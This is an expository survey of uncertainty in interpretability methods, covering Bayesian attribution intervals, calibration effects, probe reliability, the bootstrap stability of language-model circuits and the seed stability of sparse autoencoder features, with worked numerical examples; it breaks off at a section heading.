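LIME, a widely used attribution method, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, with some features switched off in each, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each feature's coefficient is its importance score. KernelSHAP works the same way but takes its weights from game theory. Both methods draw the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations.

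Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, replaced the regression with a Bayesian one. Their versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, assume that

output = φ₁*z*₁ + φ₂*z*₂ + … + error

where each *z* records whether a feature is present and each φ is that feature's importance. The error has a larger variance for copies that are less like the original. The priors on the importances and the error variance are such that the posterior again has an exact formula. Its mean equals the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP score, so the Bayesian versions leave the explanation as it was and add a credible interval, a range that contains the importance with, say, 95% posterior probability.

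One of their examples uses a model trained on records of US defendants to predict rearrest. LIME gave contradictory scores with 100 altered copies and with 2,000. The BayesLIME intervals for 100 copies overlapped, suggesting that 100 were too few to identify the most important feature. The intervals were narrower with 2,000 copies, and being female clearly ranked as the most important feature.

The posterior also allows a user to calculate how many copies she needs. She begins with a small number *S*, such as 200, and chooses the precision *W* that she wants. The number of further copies is

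*G* = 4*s*² ÷ (*π̄* × (*W* ÷ 1.96)²) − *S*

for a 95% interval, where *s*² is the regression's average squared error on the first *S* copies and *π̄* is their average weight. Slack and colleagues call *W* the width of the interval, though in their derivation it is the distance from the estimate to one end. With *s*² = 0.02, *π̄* = 0.5 and *W* = 0.05, the user needs about 46 more copies. If she halves *W*, she needs about 780 more, because the total grows with the square of the precision. On images of the handwritten digit 4, the number required varied between images from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. The intervals that resulted were close to the requested width.

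Slack and colleagues measured coverage by calculating 95% intervals from 100 copies and checking how often they contained the true importance. Across thirteen datasets, coverage was 91% to 97% for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. Strong priors made it worse. Nobody knows the true importances for these models, so the researchers used the scores from 10,000 copies instead. The test therefore shows that the intervals predict well where the same linear regression would end up with more data, but not that the regression describes the model.

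A small user study bears more directly on that question. The researchers hid the parts of handwritten digits that each method rated most important and asked 31 people to guess the digit. They guessed wrong 30.7% of the time for BayesLIME and 25.7% for LIME, which suggests that BayesLIME picked out somewhat more informative parts. But the network may rely on different parts of the digit than people do.

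### Narrow intervals around a poor fit

Suppose a model takes one input *x* between −1 and 1 and outputs *y* = *x*², so the input completely determines the output. An analyst who doesn't know this samples values of *x* evenly across the range and fits a straight line. The left half of the curve slopes down as much as the right half slopes up, so the best line has a slope of zero. The table shows the approximate interval from a standard regression.

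| Sampled inputs | 95% interval for the slope | Typical error of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.10 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.001 | 0.3 |

With a million samples the analyst is nearly certain that the slope is within 0.001 of zero, and she is right. But if she reads the slope as the importance of *x*, she will wrongly conclude that the only input has no influence on the output. The sign of the problem is the error in the last column, which doesn't shrink. Slack and colleagues prove that, in general, as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about the importances goes to zero, while the error term converges to the bias of the linear model. BayesLIME reports both, so a user who checks the error as well as the intervals can detect the problem.

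The slope changes if the analyst samples from a smaller neighbourhood. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the best line has a slope of 1.6 and fits well. Between −0.9 and −0.7, the slope is −1.6. Each interval is correct for its own range of inputs, so an importance score needs to be reported with the range of inputs it covers.

Another remedy is to fit a curve instead of a straight line, as *Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) does with a Gaussian process. The method picks each new altered input by balancing closeness to the original against uncertainty about the model's output there. It can then score a feature by how quickly the fitted function varies along it, and *x* would score highly in the example. Another version fits a sparse linear model to the chosen inputs, which brings back the original difficulty.

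*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) objects that BayesLIME and similar methods measure only how precisely the explainer has been fitted. It describes two patients with almost the same cholesterol level and sodium intake, for whom a model makes the same diagnosis. Because the boundary between the model's two diagnoses twists near these patients, the top feature may be cholesterol for one and sodium for the other. Each explanation could have a narrow uncertainty interval even though neither is a good guide to similar patients.

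The GPEC method fits a Gaussian process to the explanations of many inputs. Its kernel depends on distances measured along the decision boundary, which are longer where the boundary winds than where it is straight. Two inputs near a winding stretch therefore count as less similar, so the explanation of one is less informative about the explanation of the other, and the reported uncertainty rises. GPEC can add this uncertainty to the interval from BayesSHAP or another explainer.

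Hill and colleagues compared GPEC with BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and CXPlain, which trains a separate explaining model and uses the bootstrap to estimate how much its scores vary. On an artificial problem whose boundary oscillates in the middle, only GPEC gave clearly higher uncertainty in that region. The researchers then made models smoother by penalising complexity. On a credit dataset, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25, while BayesSHAP's barely changed from 0.019. On images of handwritten digits, however, both methods' uncertainty fell by about two thirds.

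These tests show that GPEC's uncertainty estimate responds to the shape of the decision boundary. They don't measure coverage, so a value of 0.25 doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of wrong explanations. GPEC also depends on an approximate search for the boundary, and the published version works only for classifiers.

### When the explained model is miscalibrated

BayesLIME, KernelSHAP and similar methods take the model's output probabilities as given. If the model is overconfident, the explanation is based on distorted probabilities, and a narrow interval around it won't reveal this. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) recalibrated several image classifiers after training and compared maps of important pixels before and after. In one network, calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.04. The maps changed most for two methods that use only the model's outputs, and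 less for methods based on its gradients.

The researchers tested the new maps by blurring pixels in order of their supposed importance and measuring how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Confidence fell faster after recalibration for the output-only methods, which suggests that their maps had become more faithful. The other methods improved little.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, explain part of this effect mathematically. They define the predictive power of a set of features *S* as the improvement in the model's loss when it receives those features instead of none. For the usual loss function,

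predictive power of *S* = baseline bias + information about the label − calibration error

The baseline bias depends on how the method blanks out features and is the same for every set. The information term measures how informative the model's output on *S* is about the correct label. Two sets with equally informative outputs can therefore get different importance scores if the model is worse calibrated on one of them.

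The relevant calibration error is the error on altered inputs, such as photographs with half the pixels blanked out, and recalibrating on ordinary inputs doesn't always reduce it. The usual technique, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by one constant. It helped several image classifiers, but for one, a vision transformer, it raised the largest error on altered inputs from 0.262 to 0.306. Decker and colleagues instead fitted a separate constant for each level of alteration, which cut this error to 0.008.

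On a dataset of electricity prices, they removed the three features ranked most important and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% when the recalibrated explanations were used for the ranking and by 24% when the original ones were used. Because the model is retrained, this test measures how useful the features are for the task more than how much the original model relied on them. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) also found that recalibrated explanations agreed better with the regions people look at. For one network, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.24. Agreement with people is weak evidence about a network, because the network may use different cues.

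Their guarantee for individual explanations is also weak. With probability 1 − δ, the average squared difference between the actual explanation and the one from a perfectly calibrated model is at most twice the calibration error plus √(8 ln(1/δ)). At 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values for a predicted probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference can never exceed 4. The bound is therefore uninformative, and the support for recalibration comes from the experiments.

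Recalibration of this kind keeps the order of the classes but changes their probabilities, so the recalibrated explanation applies to the new probabilities. That helps someone who wants to know which features carry information about the label, but an auditor who wants to know why a deployed model gave 99% needs an explanation of the original output, including its overconfidence.

### What has followed for language models

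Attribution requires more decisions for a language model than for a digit classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that the analyst must choose which output to explain, such as the next token or the correctness of the whole answer, and whether to alter tokens, sentences or documents. Repeated queries to a large model also take a lot of compute. According to the paper, developing a principled framework for uncertainty in attributions is an open problem.

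Part of the problem is deciding what the uncertainty should be about. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks with a posterior distribution over their weights. Sampling from this distribution gives a credible interval for each input's contribution. The interval reflects how that contribution varies across the networks that the training data would support, but an auditor usually has one network with fixed weights and wants to know whether an explanation of that network is correct.

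Much of the recent Bayesian work on language models measures the model's uncertainty about its answer instead of the tool's uncertainty about the model. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, fitted Bayesian linear regressions that predict each layer's activations from the layer before, one set for questions the model had answered correctly and one for questions it had got wrong. They then used the fit of both sets to predict whether a new answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, the best version was barely better than an ordinary probe on the raw activations at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.8119 against 0.8112 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8291 against 0.8289 for Qwen3-8B.

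Other methods also assume that confidence should fall with distance from known examples. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) describes a final layer for classifiers built on language models that accounts separately for an input's similarity to correctly classified training examples, its distance from the training data and its distance from the decision boundary. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) attaches Gaussian processes to the activations of LLaMA-3.2-3B, using about 12 million stored values from Wikipedia text. The method then treats text from another web collection as unfamiliar, although the paper notes that LLaMA's training data most likely included similar text. Similarly, low episteme in a Gaussian process probe indicates a gap in the researcher's examples, not necessarily in the model's knowledge.

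Ordinary probes on language models often rank cases well without being calibrated. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The best had an AUROC of about 0.82, but the expected calibration error among the leading probes ranged from about 15 to 22 percentage points. Recalibrating the probes on held-out labels could correct much of this error, as long as later questions come from the same population.

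*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows why a probe also needs to be compared with a simple baseline, with an interval reported for the difference. Its probe predicts from a language model's activations whether the model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a simple predictor based on the entropy of the model's output, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. With 135 families of problems, the data could not establish that reading the activations gave a better ranking. The probe's Brier score was slightly better, at 0.204 against 0.214.

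A change in the data can also make a probe miscalibrated while its top answer stays correct. The probes in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) decode a language model's probabilities in a flight-choice task. On noisier data, where the correct probabilities are flatter, the probes' estimates from the upper layers drifted away from them because the probes had learned sharper ones. According to the paper, the probes' calibration is a more likely cause than a failure of the model's representation. A Gaussian process probe is supposed to become less confident on unfamiliar activations, but its tests on random noise don't establish whether it would detect such a mild change.

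## How much circuits change when the data are resampled

Researchers who look for circuits usually publish one circuit, with no posterior or interval. To find out how much that circuit depends on their prompts, they can draw bootstrap datasets from those prompts and repeat the whole search on each one. If the resulting circuits differ a lot, a claim such as "these 20 connections perform the task" depends partly on which prompts were in the dataset.

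### From patching to a circuit

The basic experiment is activation patching, which needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt might be "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". The corrupted prompt has "Carl" in place of the second "Ben", so it gives no reason to prefer Anna to Ben. The researcher runs the clean prompt and records how far the model's score for "Anna" exceeds its score for "Ben". She then runs it again, but replaces the value that one component sends to another with the value from the corrupted prompt. The causal effect of that connection, *e*, is

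effect(*e*) = score difference with *e* patched − score difference without patching

If the difference falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the effect is −0.8. For this pair of prompts the figure is exact.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections, or edges. Exact patching takes two runs per connection and prompt, so 100 prompts would require about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score difference changes with each value:

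estimated effect(*e*) = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient at the clean value

This works well if the score difference changes at a steady rate between the two values. Suppose instead that the score difference equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, exact patching gives an effect of −1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the EAP estimate is also zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at many points between the corrupted and clean prompts. In this example the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in activation, −2, gives the correct effect. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) recommends EAP-IG as the default method in its software library for circuit discovery.

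To build a circuit, the researcher averages each connection's estimated effect over all the prompts, keeps the connections with the largest averages in absolute value, and discards any that don't lead to the model's output.

### Circuits from 100 resampled datasets

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the result varies on three tasks: naming the recipient, as in the example with Anna and Ben; matching a verb to a singular or plural noun; and completing a range of years with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

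They first computed exact effects in GPT-2 small and compared them across prompts. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. This variation is real, because a connection can matter more for some prompts than for others. For the EAP estimates, however, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds its own noise.

Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, but even a little remaining noise can change which connections make the cutoff, and so change the circuit. Suppose only one of two connections can take the last place in the circuit, and their true average effects are 0.100 and 0.095. If the effects vary independently across prompts, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the weaker connection will rank higher in about 36% of 100-prompt datasets. If the standard deviations are half the means, this will happen about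 23% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, it will almost never happen in either case.

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits of 20 connections share 14, they have 26 distinct connections in total, so the index is 14/26, or 0.54. They would have to share at least 18 for the index to exceed 0.8.

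For each model and task, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets and ran EAP-IG on each. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The overlap averaged 0.561 overall, or 0.50 without the perfect score, which comes from a circuit with only one connection. These overlaps are far above chance, because two random sets of 20 connections from GPT-2 small would rarely share even one.

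Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped more than those from bootstrap datasets, at 0.790 on average, and so did circuits from paraphrased prompts, at 0.799. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than the individual connections are to sampling noise. But a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new datasets of the same size, so it should give roughly the same overlap. When Llama-3.2-1B had to name the recipient, circuits from bootstrap datasets also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The datasets therefore probably differed in some other way, and resampling may not explain the whole gap in overlap.

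Other researchers have found more stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its circuit search on three datasets in each of four models and found overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. Seth and colleagues also used three resampled datasets and found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across six models and two tasks. However, their circuits consisted of whole components and kept 70% of them, and two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54.

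### Changing the method

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method, for example by using the median of the estimates instead of the sum. They compared seven variants with a median circuit that summarised them. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on the task with years, the median circuit had 28 connections and one variant's circuit had 10. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Given their sizes, the highest possible overlap was 10/28, or 0.36. On the recipient task, a circuit of nine connections shared one with the median circuit of six, an overlap of 0.071.

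The circuits on the recipient task were poor, with most variants disagreeing with the full model on 69% of prompts, so differences between them are less surprising than differences between good circuits would be. Seth and colleagues report a case with better circuits on the same task in GPT-2 small. A method called contextual decomposition found a circuit that recovered 89% of the model's behaviour under patching. Its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified, while the top 15 from EAP-IG included nine of them. The full circuits had many more than 15 components, so they may have overlapped more further down the ranking.

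Some connections stay in the circuit under most changes of method. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the task with years in GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30% of the circuits, and seven in more than 80%. Claims about those seven connections are therefore better supported than claims about any one complete circuit.

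### Errors that repeat on every dataset

High overlap doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient estimates with exact patching for attention heads and neurons in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of exact effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 small, which earlier work had linked to the recipient task, ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

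According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), each component's error tends to be consistent across prompts for the same task. If a method underestimates a head on every prompt, the head will be missing from the circuit in nearly every bootstrap dataset, so the circuits will be consistent but wrong about that head. The paper proposes measuring a few components exactly and using their errors to correct the other estimates.

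Zhang and Wang propose a way to flag individual components whose estimates may be wrong. They calculate a correction from how much the gradient changes between one activation and the other, then divide it by the original estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The ratio can therefore help researchers decide which components to check by exact patching, but it is not a probability of error.

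### Three kinds of variance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that some of the instability has a remedy, some reflects how models work, and some comes from the way researchers score circuits. They distinguish three kinds:

- Resampling variance: the circuit changes when the researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution.
- Rephrasing variance: the circuit changes when she rewords the prompts.
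- Sample-wise variance: a single circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well on average but seems to do very badly on some prompts.

To reduce resampling variance, they changed how EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. But an activation may change a lot during one part of the path and little during another. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

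- EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average gradient
- CEAP score = sum, over steps, of gradient × change in activation during that step

An example from their proof has two connections, A and B, whose contributions to the output are added together. The input moves from its corrupted value to its clean value in three equal steps.

| Step | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
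|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Exact patching gives effects of 0.67 for A and 1 for B. EAP-IG scores A at 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, and B at 1, so it ranks A first. It counts A's large change in the second step even though the gradient there is zero. CEAP gives the correct values of 0.67 and 1. (Both EAP-IG scores are three times too large in the paper, which doesn't affect their order.) Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks connections correctly when their contributions add up like this. The proof doesn't cover the other ways real networks combine signals.

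They tested CEAP on four GPT-2 and Pythia models with the same three tasks. For each sentence template, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each set. The circuits overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more, which is evidence that CEAP makes circuits more stable. But the CEAP circuits did not consistently reproduce the models' behaviour more accurately.

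Variance from rephrasing is harder to remove, because models seem to process different templates through different connections. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", the full model favoured the correct verb form by 12 percentage points, and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 7. When they tested a circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the same prompt, it favoured the wrong form by 22 points.

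This seems to conflict with the overlap of about 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, probably because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises this averaging for treating every prompt as an instance of the same computation. The usual procedure does not test this assumption or allow for more than one circuit.

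Suppose half the prompts in a dataset rely on ten connections and the other half rely on ten different ones. A search that averages over prompts will find all 20, and it will find the same 20 in every bootstrap dataset with a similar mix. The overlap between circuits will be close to 1, although no prompt uses the whole circuit. Researchers can detect this by running the search separately for each template. Wu and colleagues suggest using the agreement between templates to judge how confident to be about an intervention on a circuit, but they did not turn it into a probability. They also conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since a task can appear in countless templates. They tested only small models and simple tasks, so it is unclear whether larger models rely on more general circuits.

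### Why a bad score on one prompt can be harmless

Sample-wise variance depends on how researchers score a circuit. They measure how much the full model's output changes between the corrupted and clean prompts, then repeat the measurement with everything outside the circuit held at its corrupted value. The score that Wu and colleagues use is

unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's output ÷ change in the model's output)|

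If the model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.45, the gap is 0.05, and unfaithfulness, which is the gap divided by the model's change, is 0.1. If the model's output changes by only 0.005 and the circuit's by 0.055, the gap is the same but unfaithfulness is 10. In one set of prompts for GPT-2 small, most scores were low but one was about 20, even though each prompt had its own circuit. High scores were most common where the model's output hardly changed, and the gap itself tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore consider this variance largely harmless and recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing.

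This is a good reason not to treat a score of 20 as a catastrophic failure. But part of the effect is real, because on prompts where the output changes little, the importance scores are spread more evenly across connections, and a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. An auditor interested in borderline cases would still need to look at the gap on those prompts, because a small error there can reverse the model's preference.

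### The proposed bar of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report stability. As a tentative minimum, they suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and adding a caveat to circuits that fall short. In their own bootstrap results, only the circuit with one connection meets this threshold.

That case also shows a weakness of a fixed threshold, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the circuit's size. Seth and colleagues' lowest figure, 0.80, just reaches the threshold, but random circuits of the same size would get 0.54. On a scale where 0 is the random level and 1 is perfect agreement, 0.80 becomes about 0.57. For a circuit of 20 connections out of 32,491, the random level is practically zero, so no adjustment is necessary. The index also gives every connection equal weight, so a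 circuit that changes only in its minor connections can score as badly as one whose most important connections keep changing.

A researcher can raise the overlap by using more prompts, which is legitimate if the only problem is sampling noise, but readers need to know the number. The overlap is informative only alongside a test of how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, because a method that always returned the same circuit, whatever the task, would get an overlap of 1.

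A threshold of 0.8 is therefore reasonable as a prompt for caution but too crude to certify a circuit. A more useful report would give the overlap, the overlap for random circuits of the same size, the error on new prompts, and how often each connection appeared. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims for a stronger result, a guarantee that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. Resampling can also improve the circuit itself. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap to select connections with consistent scores. Together with two other changes to the selection step, this produced circuits that matched the models' behaviour better than those from earlier methods on several benchmark tasks.

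### Bootstrapped circuits as a probability distribution

Méloux and colleagues describe their set of bootstrapped circuits as a first approximation to a posterior distribution over circuits. The bootstrap distribution and the posterior are often nearly the same for a hit rate or an average, but they may not be for a circuit, because each connection is either included or left out.

A connection may appear in 50 of 100 circuits because its average effect lies right at the cutoff the researcher chose. She may know the effect precisely and have no doubt that the connection contributes, so it would be wrong to report a 50% probability that it plays a role. A connection that appears in all 100 circuits may be there only because the gradient method makes the same error on every prompt, or because it always picks the same one of several equally good circuits (non-identifiability).

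A list of frequencies also doesn't show which connections appear together. If connection A is in half the circuits and connection B is in the other half, the model may have two alternative routes. If each appears in half the circuits independently of the other, they may just be near the cutoff. Each connection has a frequency of 50% in either case, so researchers should publish the circuits themselves. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes clustered around more than one value. Méloux and colleagues note that this could reflect several distinct circuits or a few borderline connections.

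If a method selects a connection in 90% of resampled datasets, we can predict that it would select that connection in about nine out of ten new datasets of the same kind and size. Researchers can test this prediction by drawing new datasets. Before treating the 90% as a calibrated probability that the connection belongs to the model's real mechanism, they would have to check such frequencies on networks whose circuits they already know.

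## How much dictionary features change when training is repeated

Dictionary features come from a training process that starts from random numbers, unlike the components in a circuit, which exist before anyone searches for it. If a researcher trains a second dictionary on the same activations from a different random start, the second dictionary may not contain anything like feature 4123 of the first. The chance that it does is called the feature's seed stability, after the "seed", the number that determines the random start.

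### Training a dictionary and matching two of them

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

- *z* = σ(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc)
- *ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec

The function σ sets weak values to zero, and each column of *W*dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to reduce

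loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + α × penalty on the strengths

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that grows when the dictionary uses many features at once. In older ReLU dictionaries, the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths. TopK dictionaries need no penalty because they keep only the *k* largest strengths for each token. A dictionary for GPT-2 might have 16,384 features for activations of 768 numbers, with 64 features active at a time. Many different dictionaries do nearly equally well on this loss, and the random initialization influences which one training reaches.

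The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,041 in another. Researchers compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both pair with the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. Such a match is not due to chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1. The two features can still differ noticeably, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

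### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the share was 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

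The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or the number active at a time, and it rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries and a related type called Gated, both trained with a penalty on feature strengths, overlapped more than TopK dictionaries. Earlier researchers had found over 90% overlap for GPT-2, but with smaller ReLU dictionaries.

Dictionary features also change with the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full dictionary, but only 2% of the features matched in BatchTopK, a variant of TopK. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. For ReLU dictionaries, the figures were 28% and 47%. A researcher who judged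 these dictionaries by reconstruction alone would have stopped training long before the features stabilized.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that high consistency is achievable, and report an average cosine of 0.80 between paired features in TopK dictionaries trained on language-model activations. This figure is not the share of features that match. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found almost the same average best-match cosine, 0.79, but only 64% of the features had a match above 0.7 in both of the other runs. The optimistic and pessimistic figures may therefore describe much the same level of consistency.

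Song and colleagues also tested artificial activations built from 16 known features, three of them active at a time. TopK dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features, against 0.63 for ReLU dictionaries, and agreement between runs rose along with agreement with the true features. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking. One likely reason is that the TopK dictionary in the artificial test had the right number of features and the right *k*, which nobody knows for a language model.

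A theorem that Song and colleagues adapt gives conditions under which two dictionaries must agree, apart from the order and scale of their features. Both must rebuild the data exactly from *k* features at a time, different sets of strengths must never produce the same activation, and the data must include a special set of examples. The size of that set is

*k* × (number of ways to choose *k* features from the dictionary)²

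For 16 features with three active, this number is 940,800. For 16,384 features with 64 active, it is more than 10³⁶⁰, so the theorem can't guarantee agreement for real dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result, in which two dictionaries become more alike with more data if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. Neither condition is known to hold for language models.

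### A reappearance probability for each feature

An average overlap doesn't tell an auditor whether the particular feature she wants to use would come back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate this for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, took one as the anchor, and checked the other 95 for a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to each anchor feature. The estimate is

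reappearance probability = dictionaries with a match ÷ dictionaries checked

A feature with a match in 71 of the 95 gets 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 82%. The average over all features was also about 75%, much higher than the 30% for Llama. But the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and the encoder vectors didn't have to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time. The table compares types of dictionary, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 layer. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

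| Dictionary type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The most stable type of dictionary also has the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, comes closest to avoiding this trade-off between stability and reconstruction. More training improves stability only up to a point, since the share of TopK features that were unstable levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

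Stable features also matter more than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a number of stable features from the reconstruction and measured the damage, then did the same with four times as many unstable features, because unstable features activate less than half as often. Removing the stable features still reduced explained variance much more. It also worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions more when the researchers fed the reconstruction back into the model.

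Automated explanations of stable and unstable features also differ. Among explanations that scored reasonably well, 39% of those for unstable features mention a "substring", as in "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", compared with 11% for stable features. The word "phrase" appears in 4% of explanations for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. An auditor looking for deception would probably care more about the kind of feature that tends to be stable.

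### Stable subspaces with unstable features

An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise, because two dictionaries may cover the same region of activation space with different directions. Similarly, someone can describe every position on a flat map with axes pointing north and east, or describe the same map with those axes turned by any angle.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial activations with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, eight of them active at a time. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly. But the subspaces the dictionaries learned for these 20 features were far more similar across seeds than random subspaces would be. The dictionaries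 found roughly the right plane but divided it into different features, which is a case of non-identifiability.

GPT-2 shows a similar pattern. The unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of variation among the unstable features in one dictionary accurately described those in the others. Gerasimov and colleagues stress that this supports one mechanism but doesn't prove that it produces every unstable feature. Where it applies, a researcher could make a reproducible claim about the subspace, such as how much removing the whole subspace changes the output, even though she couldn't defend a claim about one direction within it.

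### Predicting stability from a single run

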